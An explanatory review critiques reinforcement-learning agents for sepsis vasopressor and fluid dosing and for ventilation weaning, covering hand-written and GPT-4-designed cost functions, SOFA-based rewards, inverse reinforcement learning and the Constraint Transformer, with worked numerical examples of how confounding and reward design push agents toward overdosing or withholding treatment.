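Most of the sepsis agents described so far choose from a few dose levels, so they can never recommend more than the median of the highest level. An agent that picks any dose on a continuous scale lacks this protection. Fang and colleagues trained such an agent on MIMIC-III records, using a design Yong Huang and co-workers published in 2022, and compared its vasopressor recommendations with the doses physicians gave.

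| Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Physicians | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 between steps | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change above 0.9 between steps | 1.88% | 20.62% |

Almost every dose above 0.75 was also above 0.9, so the agent rarely chose a moderately high dose. This is probably because of the algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate the value of any dose and a second network to output a dose. DDPG keeps adjusting the second network's output toward doses with higher estimated values. If the estimated value keeps rising beyond the doses in the records, the recommended dose moves to the top of the permitted range.

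The percentages for dose changes probably have a different denominator from the percentages for doses. A dose can change by more than 0.75 only if it is above 0.75 before or after the change, and each dose above 0.75 can account for at most two such changes. Doses were above 0.75 in 7.44% of steps, so changes this large could occur in only about 15% of steps, or slightly more if the records are short. Fang and colleagues may have counted patients instead of steps for this measure, as Jia and colleagues did.

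### A cost for exceeding two limits

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent which doses are too high. Fang and colleagues wrote a cost function with one limit for each treatment:

c = [fluid above 2,000 mL in four hours] + [vasopressor above 1 µg/kg/min].

Each violation carries a one-point penalty. Fang and colleagues used this penalty to train a different kind of agent, a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). Its largest vasopressor dose for any patient was 0.0011 µg/kg/min, less than a fortieth of the lowest usual starting dose. They concluded that this was too little to have any therapeutic effect.

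This agent was perfectly safe by the measures in the table above because it never gave more than 0.75 or changed the dose by more than 0.75. Neither the cost function nor the test counted the harm of withholding treatment, though a patient in septic shock who needs a vasopressor and receives none may die of low blood pressure. A test for overdosing must also check for patients left untreated, for example by counting untreated low blood pressure, as Festor and colleagues did.

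The result is also puzzling because doses below the limit carry no penalty, so the agent could have given 0.2, or even 0.9. Physicians went above 0.9 in only 1.71% of cases, so an agent that copied them but capped doses at 1 would have met the limits while treating nearly every patient as the physicians did.

### Possible reasons for the near-zero doses

Fang and colleagues do not explain why the agent stopped so far below the limit, so what follows is inferred from how a CDT works. In training, the network receives the patient's history together with the total reward and total cost still to come, and learns to predict the doctor's next dose. In use, the designer enters a target reward and a target cost, and the network recommends doses typical of a record with those totals.

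Fang and colleagues do not report the target cost. If it was zero, the agent may have imitated patients who never needed a vasopressor, since they never exceed the vasopressor limit. This can explain only part of the withholding, because most treated patients also stayed below the limit. Suppose 20 patients in 100 receive the drug and two of them exceed the limit of 1 µg/kg/min. Of the 98 patients with zero cost, 18 still receive the drug, so the share falls only from 20% to 18%. Even if the fluid limit excluded half of the treated patients and no untreated ones, about 11% of the remaining patients would be on the drug.

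The network seems to have settled on the most common treatment, no vasopressor, for every patient. Recommending an average dose to everyone would have produced larger doses. If doctors give 0.2 in 15% of steps and nothing in the others, the average is 0.03, which is 27 times the agent's largest dose.

The same agent trained without any cost still recommended unsafe doses, so the cost function played a part. But when Fang and colleagues replaced that function with a cost learned from physicians' records, the largest dose was still only 0.11, suggesting that the agent tended towards low doses under either cost. A scaling error is also possible, for example if the program did not convert the network's output back into clinical units. Varying the target cost and plotting the resulting doses would be a simple test of the first explanation.

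The permitted total cost matters as much as the cost function. Fang and colleagues also trained two algorithms, BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE, with a cost limit κ of 10 and records of at most ten steps. If κ applies to the whole record, an agent could exceed the vasopressor limit at every step and still satisfy the constraint, as long as it kept fluids below 2,000 mL. The same two dose limits could therefore have almost no effect on one agent and accompany a near-total withdrawal of treatment in another.

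### SOFA counts the drug as illness

The reward may also have discouraged treatment. Fang and colleagues based it entirely on the SOFA score:

r = −0.25 × tanh(SOFA now − 6) − 0.2 × (SOFA afterwards − SOFA now).

The first term penalizes a SOFA score above 6, where mortality rises sharply, and the second penalizes any increase. SOFA measures circulation partly by how much vasopressor the patient is receiving. A MAP below 70 without a vasopressor scores 1 point, norepinephrine up to 0.1 µg/kg/min scores 3, and any higher dose scores 4. This works for describing illness, because patients who need the drug are usually sicker than those who don't. It causes a problem in a reward because the agent controls the drug, so the reward can penalize it for starting or increasing treatment.

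Suppose a patient has a MAP of 60, no vasopressor and a SOFA score of 6. Norepinephrine at 0.15 raises the MAP to 70, but it also raises the circulation score from 1 to 4 and the total from 6 to 9. The agent loses 0.6 points of reward for the increase, then about 0.25 at every step while the total stays at 9. If it stops the drug and the MAP falls to 45, the circulation score returns to 1 and the agent gains 0.6 points of reward. To make up for starting the drug, the other organ scores would have to improve by a total of three points, which may take longer than the record lasts.

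Given a high target reward, a CDT is meant to choose doses like those in records with a low or falling SOFA score, and many of these records come from patients who never needed a vasopressor. This would reinforce the effect of a zero target cost.

The DDPG agent also had a SOFA reward, yet it overdosed. Every dose above 0.1 gets the same SOFA score, so a SOFA reward can discourage necessary treatment without limiting excessive doses.

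### What the two limits leave out

Even if the agent had treated patients normally, the cost function would have been a poor description of safe dosing. Fang and colleagues point out that it assigns the same penalty to any violation. The penalty is one point whether a patient receives 2,001 mL of fluid or 3,000 mL, so once the agent has crossed the limit, giving more fluid adds no further penalty. Penalizing the excess as a proportion of the limit would fix this, giving 0.0005 for the first patient and 0.5 for the second.

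Other omissions are harder to repair. The fluid limit does not adjust for body weight, so it allows 40 mL/kg for a 50 kg patient but only 20 mL/kg for a 100 kg patient. The sepsis guideline suggests at least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours, so the limit would classify following it as unsafe for any patient over about 67 kg.

The cost also leaves out everything before the current step. An agent can give 2,000 mL at each of six consecutive steps, or 12 litres in a day, without penalty. It can also hold a patient at 0.95 µg/kg/min of vasopressor for 72 hours without penalty, while a single step at 1.05 adds a point to the cost, even though the patient receives about a sixteenth as much of the drug in total. A jump from zero to 0.95 also adds no penalty, although sudden changes were the larger of the two problems in the DDPG agent.

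Finally, the limits are the same for every patient. Fang and colleagues give the example of a patient who cannot tolerate vasopressors at all, for whom the right maximum might be zero. A higher maximum might suit patients like those Auchet and colleagues followed, many of whom survived on very high doses.

### A cost function written by GPT-4

Fang and colleagues next gave the same background knowledge to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to design the cost. It kept both limits and added a third term:

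[vasopressor dose − previous dose > threshold].

This covers only half of one of the missing rules, because the formula as printed uses the signed difference, which penalizes a sudden rise but ignores a sudden fall. Stopping a dose of 0.9 at once gives a difference of −0.9, which is below any positive threshold, even though norepinephrine's instructions warn about abrupt withdrawal. Taking the absolute value would correct this. The term also needs the previous dose, which is not among the 48 patient features, although a CDT receives it as part of the history.

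To compare the costs, Fang and colleagues selected equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and ranked them by how far the agent's dose was from the doctor's. The score is the percentage of survivors in the closer half. If closeness had nothing to do with survival, the score would be about 50%. The table gives the scores for fluids and vasopressors combined.

| Algorithm | No cost | Hand-written cost | GPT-4's cost |
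|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| COptiDICE | 51.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| CDT | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.4 |

GPT-4's cost had the best score of the three with two algorithms and the worst with CDT. These scores are weak evidence of which cost is safer, because the measure favors low doses through the same confounding that Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated in 2018. The CDT agent with the hand-written cost gave practically no vasopressor, yet it scored 59.9% for vasopressors alone, compared with 51.5% for the DDPG agent. Fang and colleagues do not report the largest dose under GPT-4's cost, so that agent may have withheld treatment as well.

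### Newer rewards from language models

Researchers have since given language models more of the design work. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, supplied a model with statistics on each recorded measurement, including how often it was missing and how strongly it correlated with death and with treatment. The model chose the most relevant measurements in repeated runs. The researchers kept those that won a majority vote and had clinicians check them. The model then wrote several candidate rewards as computer code, all of the form

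reward = γ × health score afterwards − health score before − λ × treatment cost.

The health score rises as measurements approach normal, and it gives less weight to old readings. If two treatments lead to the same improvement, the milder one receives a higher reward. Xu and colleagues compare the formula to the Lagrangian in constrained reinforcement learning, but it has no limit κ, so it works as a reward penalty. One advantage over SOFA is that the penalty for treatment is a separate term that a clinician can inspect and change.

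It is difficult to choose among the candidates without trying them on patients. One criterion was how well a candidate's total reward in past records correlated with survival and a stable SOFA score. Confounding by indication can make an excessive treatment penalty score well on this criterion. In an invented group of 100 patients, 50 are mildly ill and receive no drug, and 45 of them survive. The other 50 are severely ill and all receive the drug. Thirty of them survive, but only 20 would have survived without it. A reward that subtracts a point for using the drug has a correlation of 0.35 with survival, although the drug saved ten lives. Another criterion, efficiency, subtracts the dose directly and so favors penalties on treatment even more.

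Xu and colleagues report estimated values 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians' on sepsis, ventilation and dialysis tasks. They estimated these with weighted importance sampling, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and the percentages refer to a reward score rather than lives saved. The results suggest that a language model can write a usable reward, but they don't show whether its treatment penalty is the right size.

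Other recent projects use a language model as the agent but still set the reward by hand. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a sepsis agent with the SOFA and lactate formula, and the same three constants, from Raghu and colleagues' 2017 study. It adds a fixed penalty of 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines. The program then divides the total by ten and cuts it off at −2, so once a patient's record has reached −20 points, further violations don't lower the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead has a language model score discharge summaries, from which a program learns the reward.

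### Vasopressor penalties in two 2026 simulators

Hand-written penalties on vasopressors also remain in use in simulation. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built a benchmark of 770 simulated sepsis patients, each fitted to the record of one MIMIC-III patient. The reward at each moment is

−SOFA − λ × vasopressor dose,

where SOFA is a smoothed version of the score with vasopressor thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 µg/kg/min. A separate safety cost adds one point if the vasopressor dose reaches a set limit, one if lactate reaches 4 mmol/L and one if blood oxygen saturation falls to 88%. A high dose therefore counts against the agent three times, in the SOFA score, in the extra penalty and in the safety cost.

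The simulation, by contrast, does not directly represent the drug's main benefit, because blood pressure is not among the six variables that describe a sepsis patient. In the hand-written equations that form part of each simulated patient, a vasopressor only raises lactate and lowers urine output. Severe vasoconstriction can do both, but in septic shock, restoring blood pressure can also improve blood flow to the organs. A neural network adds a correction learned from the patient's record, so the simulator could still reflect some indirect benefit. Wang and colleagues present MedGym as a way to compare algorithms and say it is not a validated model of treatment effects.

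*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from June 2026 by an overlapping team, used the same kind of reward and equations to train agents on a simulation of a single patient. Two versions of the constrained agent, one with fixed treatment times and one with flexible times, kept vasopressor doses close to zero. In one set of tests, the flexible version had a perfect safety rate, meaning that lactate stayed below 8.5 mmol/L from hour 20 onwards in every run. Without a blood pressure reading, nobody can tell whether this patient needed the drug. The agents learned by trial and error in the simulator, so they can't have learned their low doses by imitating untreated patients. A reward that repeatedly penalizes the drug, in a simulation that barely represents its benefit, is enough to explain the low doses.

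MedGym's second set of simulated patients, who have acute hypotension, avoids much of this problem. Their state includes mean arterial pressure (MAP), and the reward gives 1 point while MAP is between 65 and 80 mmHg and less outside that range. Because the reward stops rising at 65, the agent gains nothing by raising MAP further. The vasopressor penalty is 0.8 × (dose as a share of the maximum)², and a further penalty applies when lactate is above 2 mmol/L.

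A clinician can use these numbers to work out when the designers consider a dose worthwhile. A MAP of 60 earns 0.84 points, so raising it to 65 gains 0.16, and the penalty exceeds that gain once the dose passes about 45% of the maximum. A MAP of 50 earns −0.44, so raising it to 65 gains 1.44, which justifies even the maximum dose. These calculations ignore lactate and later effects, but a doctor who disagrees with the balance can say which number to change.

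Even with the same reward, care differed greatly depending on the patient model used in training. In tests on ten simulated patients with flexible treatment times, agents trained on a patient's own simulator kept MAP at 65 or above 96% of the time. An agent trained on a model of many patients combined did so only 54% of the time. Hospital use would be closer to the combined model, because real patients don't have their own simulators.

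## Inferring clinicians' rewards from ventilation and sedation records

MedGym's designers decided themselves how to weigh blood pressure against vasopressor dose. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such trade-offs from doctors' behaviour. It looks for a reward that would make their recorded decisions good ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy.

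Several researchers have tried to infer clinicians' rewards from records of mechanical ventilation, where doctors have to balance two risks. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, link long ventilation, and the heavy sedation that goes with it, to pneumonia, delirium and death. But if doctors remove the breathing tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back, which can lead to an even longer stay. Prasad and colleagues chose the balance between these risks by hand, and note that doctors disagree about the best way to wean a patient.

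### From decisions to weights

The usual method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has listed:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

One feature might be a heart rate in the normal range, and another might be an extra hour on the ventilator. The program starts with a guess at each feature's weight, trains a policy on the resulting reward and compares that policy with the doctors' decisions. It then adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to those decisions, and repeats.

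In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can perform about as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average total of every feature earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

The reward is much harder to determine. In the invented example below, keeping a patient on the ventilator scores 0, and the last three columns give the expected score for extubation.

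| Reward for success / failure | 90% chance of success | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| +1 / −5 | 0.4 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| 0 / 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose doctors extubate every patient with a 90% chance of success and none with a 40% chance. The first two rewards are both consistent with these decisions, as is any reward that makes failure between 0.67 and 9 times as bad as success is good. The constant reward is also consistent with them because it makes every decision equally good. The first two rewards lead to different decisions for a patient with a 70% chance, but the records contain no such patient, so we can't tell which of the two better matches the doctors' choices.

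Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch write in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not remove it.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by assuming that doctors usually, but not always, choose the better action:

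P(a | s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

The program calculates Q from the candidate reward, and α sets how consistent the doctors are. A constant reward now fits badly, because it predicts that doctors choose at random. Other ambiguities remain. For example, doubling every weight and halving α leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Seven weights from 707 admissions

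In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) applied the Bayesian method to MIMIC-III. They excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or were not successfully discharged from hospital. Of the remaining admissions, they used 707 in which patients received the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the agent chooses whether the patient is on the ventilator and picks one of four propofol levels. Its state has 13 features, including vital signs, ventilator settings, age and whether the patient is currently ventilated.

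The reward has seven terms, which Yu and colleagues took from Prasad's study. Clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania had supplied the thresholds.

| Weight | Term | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH in range | 0.26 |
| C2 | Penalty for a change of over 20% in these signs | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Staying off | 0.12 |
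| C5 | Penalty for each oxygen criterion failed while off | 0.08 |
| C6 | Staying on | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for going back on | 0.02 |

The oxygen criteria are a blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%, no more than 50% oxygen in the inhaled air, and a low pressure setting on the ventilator.

Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, but it did not converge. They blamed features that depended on length of stay and the number of intubations, because bed shortages and doctors' personal preferences affected both. In the Bayesian method, the program changes the reward weights slightly, trains a policy on the new weights, and is more likely to keep the change if it makes the recorded decisions more probable.

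### Agreement with doctors

The table compares the inferred weights with equal weights and three random sets.

| Weights | C4 (staying off) | C6 (staying on) | Ventilator agreement | Sedative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% |

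The inferred weights barely beat equal weights, which use no information about what doctors care about. The ventilator figure is also less impressive than it looks, because patients rarely go on or off a ventilator in any given ten-minute step. The test admissions averaged about 1,065 steps. Over an admission of that length with one intubation and one extubation, a rule that never changed anything would agree with the doctors 99.8% of the time while missing both the intubation and the extubation.

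Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritised stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator. The conclusion about ventilator time depends on the sign of C6, which they describe as a cost for each additional hour on the ventilator. However, their formula, like the one in Prasad's study, adds C6 to the reward. The program appears to have added it too, since the table shows high ventilator agreement only when C6 was at least as large as C4. With C6 as a cost, equal weights would have favoured extubating patients as soon as they met the criteria, and Prasad and colleagues say doctors are often more cautious than this.

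If C6 is a reward, its high value means the opposite of what Yu and colleagues concluded. The agent would then earn 0.28 per step for keeping a patient who is ready for extubation on the ventilator and only 0.12 per step once the patient is off it, so apart from any effect on vital signs, it would have no incentive to extubate. The inference could not have corrected a wrong sign because it limited every weight to between 0 and 1.

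The evidence on vital signs is also weak. Age, heart rate and breathing rate influenced the learned policy most, but the ranking was much the same with equal weights, so it probably reflects the formula more than the doctors' priorities. As printed, the formula gives heart rate far more influence than pH. Its first term changes by about 1 before weighting when heart rate rises from 125 to 135, but by less than 0.1 when pH falls from 7.4 to 7.0, a life-threatening acidosis.

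Yu and colleagues did not ask clinicians whether the weights matched their priorities. They claim better control of vital signs and reintubation, but their results measure only how well the policy agreed with the treatment patients received. They defined "expert" care as a single intubation followed by a successful breathing trial. Agreement on sedatives was 44.5% for these patients and 63.4% for patients intubated more than once, so the policy's sedation was closer to the care they considered worse.

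### Training for reward and imitation together

A year later, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, added direct imitation of doctors to the training. Their method uses three neural networks. The actor chooses a treatment, the critic estimates its long-term reward, and the supervisor learns from the doctors' choices. The actor maximises

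J = (1 − ε) × J_RL − ε × J_SL,

where J_RL is the expected reward, J_SL is the gap between the actor's choices and the doctors', and ε sets the balance. At ε = 0 this is an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, and at ε = 1 it is pure imitation.

| Result | Without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes to reach 99% ventilator agreement | 60 | 20 |
| Final ventilator agreement | 99.48% | 99.55% |
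| Sedative agreement | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Mean squared error in sedative dose | 3.10 | 2.49 |

Supervision made training about three times as fast and brought the sedative doses closer to the doctors'. It may also have improved sedative agreement. The reported overall agreement is 41.5% both with and without supervision, but the figure without supervision looks wrong, because agreement in the three patient subgroups was 34%, 35% and 41%, which cannot average 41.5%. With supervision, the subgroup figures were 37%, 38% and 47%.

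The dose error is still large. If Yu and colleagues measured it in dose levels numbered 0 to 3, random guessing would give an error of 2.5 on doses spread evenly over the four levels.

A policy trained to copy doctors should act more like them, so these results do not show that it treats patients better, and the study did not measure patient outcomes.

### Habits, shortages and missing information

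Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that whatever doctors did reflects what they wanted. Prasad and colleagues point out that a successful extubation shows only that the patient was ready by then, though the patient may have been ready much earlier. If a unit avoids extubating at night because few staff are on duty, patients may stay on the ventilator for hours after they are ready. A program without data on staffing may then infer that the doctors value ventilation.

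A similar error occurs when doctors had information that the program lacks. Prasad's agent received the patient's level of consciousness and current sedative doses, but the 13 features in the 2019 study included neither. An agitated patient and an unresponsive one can have the same 13 measurements but need different doses, so the doctors' choices look inconsistent based on those measurements alone.

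*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far missing information could explain clinicians' treatment decisions. On MIMIC-IV records of patients with low blood pressure, the standard method matched 63% of those decisions. When the researchers let each patient's reward differ from the shared one, keeping the differences as small as possible, the match rose to 89%. When they hid everything except the time, the differences had to be more than twice as large to reach a similar match.

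This method assumes that the doctors acted almost optimally and measures how much information would then have to be missing from the records. It cannot test that assumption. The program fits the differences to each patient's recorded treatment, so it would handle a doctor's habit the same way as an unrecorded symptom.

Another approach is to remove questionable decisions from the data. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, inferred a reward from MIMIC-IV records, discarded the half of patients whose treatment fitted it worst, and inferred the reward again. They found no significant link between being in the discarded half and dying in hospital, so departing from the consensus was not a clear sign of bad care. Pruning also cannot remove a habit that most doctors share, because that habit is part of the consensus.

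Their sepsis results suggest that the inferred reward can be high for conditions that doctors were treating rather than trying to bring about. In the 25 patient states with the highest rewards, the inhaled air averaged 97% oxygen, and after pruning it averaged 100%. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing. The method may have rewarded these states simply because patients often passed through them.

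Some recent methods drop the assumption that a doctor has one fixed aim. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) divides each record into stretches with separate rewards, since a doctor's aims change with the patient's condition. On septic shock cases from MIMIC, this raised the F1 score for predicting doctors' decisions from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. On a second hospital dataset, adding lower-quality cases to the training data reduced the score from 0.70 to 0.65, and ranking the cases by quality did not restore it. These scores measure agreement with doctors rather than benefit to patients.

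*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward that ranks good decisions above bad ones, but it needs hand-written rules to identify the bad ones. One of its sepsis rules labels a decision as bad if the SOFA score then rises, lactate is rising and at least 4 mmol/L, and mean blood pressure is outside 70 to 80 mmHg. This rule can label a treatment as bad because of a decline that would have happened anyway. The learned policy's estimated mortality was 11.9%, compared with 21.4% under the doctors, but the off-policy evaluation had an effective sample of only 860 treatment steps out of 37,915.

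### A maximum dose as a weighted preference

A weighted sum, like the 30-point penalties that Festor and colleagues used, lets an agent break a rule if it gains enough elsewhere. If C6 is a penalty, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the weights from the 2019 study subtract 0.08 for each failed oxygen criterion. Extubating a patient who fails all three scores 0.18 − 3 × 0.08, or −0.06, and each later step off the ventilator scores −0.12. Each step on the ventilator scores −0.28. Leaving vital signs aside, the agent therefore scores higher by extubating a patient whose lungs are not ready, even though a doctor would normally treat the failed criteria as a reason to wait.

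The same reward could not express a maximum sedative dose under any weights, because none of its seven terms measures propofol or depth of sedation. An overdose lowers the score only if it disturbs heart rate, breathing rate or pH. Propofol can also cause dangerously low blood pressure, but the reward has no term for blood pressure.

Adding a penalty for exceeding a maximum dose would only partly solve the problem. Suppose no doctor ever exceeded the maximum, and doing so would have gained at most 3 points in any recorded case. Any penalty above 3 would explain their behaviour. But if exceeding the maximum would gain 5 points for a new patient, an agent with a penalty of 4 would exceed it and an agent with a penalty of 10 would not. The records give little basis for choosing between these penalties.

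The Bayesian formula favours larger penalties when violations never occur, but it always gives a violation some probability. With two options and α = 1, it gives a probability of about 5% that a doctor chooses an option that is 3 points worse. The penalty would have to be very large compared with the other terms to explain thousands of decisions without a violation. In the 2019 study the weights add up to 1, so a penalty weight that large would leave almost nothing for the others. Fang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by taking the reward as known and inferring which actions doctors treat as forbidden.

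## Inferring safety constraints from treatment records with the Constraint Transformer

Fang and colleagues used inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and looks for actions that would increase it but that experts avoid. If doctors repeatedly avoid such actions, they are probably following a rule that the reward doesn't include.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with an agent that learns to cross a grid. At first the agent takes the shortest route to the goal, while the expert's recorded path goes around part of the grid. The program forbids the squares that the agent entered but the expert avoided, then trains the agent again. If the new route cuts through another area that the expert avoided, the program forbids that area too. This repeats until the agent reproduces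 the expert's path.

The reward has to be known because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour. A doctor who never gives 1.2 µg/kg/min of vasopressor may consider it unsafe, or may just see no benefit in it. According to the survey, these methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming the reward is observable. The designer can be fairly sure that an expert on a grid wants a short path, but has to guess what doctors in intensive care are trying to achieve, and a wrong guess leads to wrong constraints.

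### Learning which doses are off limits

Most of these methods assume that experts favour records with a high total reward but choose with some randomness. For a whole record τ of states and treatments, the maximum-entropy likelihood is

P(τ | φ) = exp(R(τ)) × φ(τ) / Z(φ).

R(τ) is the known total reward of a record τ. The feasibility function φ lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted), and its value for a whole record is the product of the feasibilities of the individual steps. Z(φ) is the sum of exp(R) × φ over all possible records, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program searches for the φ that makes the doctors' records most probable.

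The invented example below has one decision, three possible doses and 100 similar patients.

| Dose (µg/kg/min) | Known reward | Prediction with no rule | Doctors' choices | Prediction if 1.2 is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 27 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 24% | 73 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 3 | 67% | 0 | 0% |

If doctors had followed the reward, they would have given a dose of 1.2 to two thirds of the patients, but they never gave it. A rule forbidding that dose makes each recorded choice about three times as probable, so the records of ten patients are more than 50,000 times as probable with the rule as without it.

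The evidence is strong because 1.2 has a high reward. Suppose there were a fourth dose with a reward of −2, which doctors also never gave. They would rarely choose it even if it were allowed, so forbidding it would make all 100 choices together only about four times as probable. The method therefore learns most about dangerous actions with high rewards, which an agent trained on that reward is also most likely to choose.

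Doctors make exceptions to most rules, so φ is often a neural network that can output any value from 0 to 1. If two of the 100 patients had received 1.2, the best-fitting feasibility for that dose would be about 0.01. The cost of an action is then

c = 1 − φ,

or 0.99 for this dose. An agent can train on this cost with a limit κ on the expected total, just as it would with a cost written by hand.

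To improve φ, the program follows the gradient of the log-likelihood. For N doctors' records, this is

Σ ∇ log φ(doctor's record) − N × E[∇ log φ(agent's record)].

The first term raises the feasibility of what doctors did, and the second lowers the feasibility of what the agent does. Anything equally common in both sets of records cancels out. Training alternates between updating φ and retraining the agent under the new cost. In the example, the first agent gives 1.2 to two thirds of patients, so the feasibility of 1.2 falls. The next agent chooses between 0.1 and 0.3 in the same proportions as the doctors, so φ stops changing.

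The usual approach to inferring constraints has three interdependent layers of optimisation, so Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a designer could build the constraint into the reward instead. For dosing, the designer would then again have to choose how large a penalty to set.

### Adding treatment history and generated patients

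Fang and colleagues developed the Constraint Transformer to overcome two obstacles to using earlier methods in hospitals. Those methods assumed that an expert's decision depends only on the current state, and they needed an environment in which the agent could try out actions.

The Constraint Transformer processes the patient's history with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. At each step, an attention mechanism weights the contents of that step and the earlier ones, then combines them. The mechanism is *causal*, meaning it cannot use later steps. Otherwise, the network could evaluate a dose using what happened to the patient afterwards, which nobody knows when choosing the dose.

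With the history available, the cost of a dose can depend on how the patient reached it. For example, 0.9 µg/kg/min could have a low cost for a patient who was on 0.85 four hours earlier and a high cost for one who was on nothing. The hand-written cost function gave both patients the same cost. GPT-4's version included a term for sudden increases, but someone still had to choose its threshold.

A second component gives more weight to critical steps. Suppose a record has ten steps, nine with a cost of 0.05 and one with a cost of 0.9. The plain average is only 0.135, despite the dangerous step. If the network puts half of the total weight on that step, the weighted cost is 0.475. The network learns the weights from data, giving more weight to steps that help it distinguish the two sets of records, and a clinician might not consider the same steps critical.

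The remaining problem is that computing the gradient requires examples of unsafe behaviour, and a hospital cannot let an agent treat patients unsafely to collect them. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a generative world model on the records to produce new sequences of states and treatments. They used it to generate sequences with an unusually high total reward, which they labelled "violating". They reasoned that if doctors could have earned more reward but did not, the extra reward probably required something unsafe.

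The feasibility function then learns to give high values to the doctors' records and low values to the generated ones. Finally, a constrained agent trains on the resulting cost. In the main experiment, this agent was the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), the same type that had almost stopped giving vasopressors under the hand-written limits.

### Results on sepsis

With the learned cost, the CDT agent's largest vasopressor dose was 0.11 µg/kg/min, a hundred times the maximum under the hand-written cost and about the usual starting dose for norepinephrine. It therefore never exceeded 0.75 µg/kg/min or changed the dose by more than that between steps. The unconstrained DDPG agent often exceeded both thresholds.

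Fang and colleagues again used the closeness score, which is the survival rate among the half of patients whose treatment was closest to the agent's recommendations. They take a higher score as a sign that a strategy has lower mortality. The CDT agent with the learned cost scored 57.15% for fluids, 65.20% for vasopressors and 60.00% for the two combined, compared with about 51% for DDPG.

Most of the gain in the combined score came from the type of agent, since CDT scored 58.9% without a cost function. The learned cost function added 1.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 1.6 points that chance alone would produce in a test with 500 survivors and 500 deaths. In some comparisons using other algorithms, the hand-written cost function or GPT-4's scored higher than the learned one.

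The comparison also left out ICSDICE, a closely related method that infers constraints from a fixed set of records without interacting with an environment. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) had already published it in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. Testing against it would have shown whether the attention and the generated data improve on an existing offline method. The comparison with fixed costs by Fang and colleagues cannot show this.

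Fang and colleagues also applied the method to mechanical ventilation. They report that across their medical scenarios, it identified unsafe states, reduced unsafe behaviour and produced strategies that approximated lower mortality. Testing a second type of treatment makes it less likely that the method works only on vasopressor data. But ventilator records have the same confounding. Patients with failing lungs get more oxygen and higher pressures, and they die more often, so a policy with gentle settings would resemble the treatment that survivors received whether or not gentle settings help.

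### Why giving less can score higher

The invented example below shows how the closeness score can favour low vasopressor doses. It has 100 patients who survived and 100 who died. Doctors gave more of the drug to sicker patients.

| Dose doctors gave (µg/kg/min) | Survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 30 |

An agent that recommends no drug for anyone comes closest to the doctors' doses for the 100 patients in the first row. Of these, 65 survived, so the agent scores 65%, almost exactly the Constraint Transformer's score for vasopressors. An agent that recommends 0.8 for everyone scores 35%, because it comes closest to the doctors' doses for the other half of the patients, those in the other two rows.

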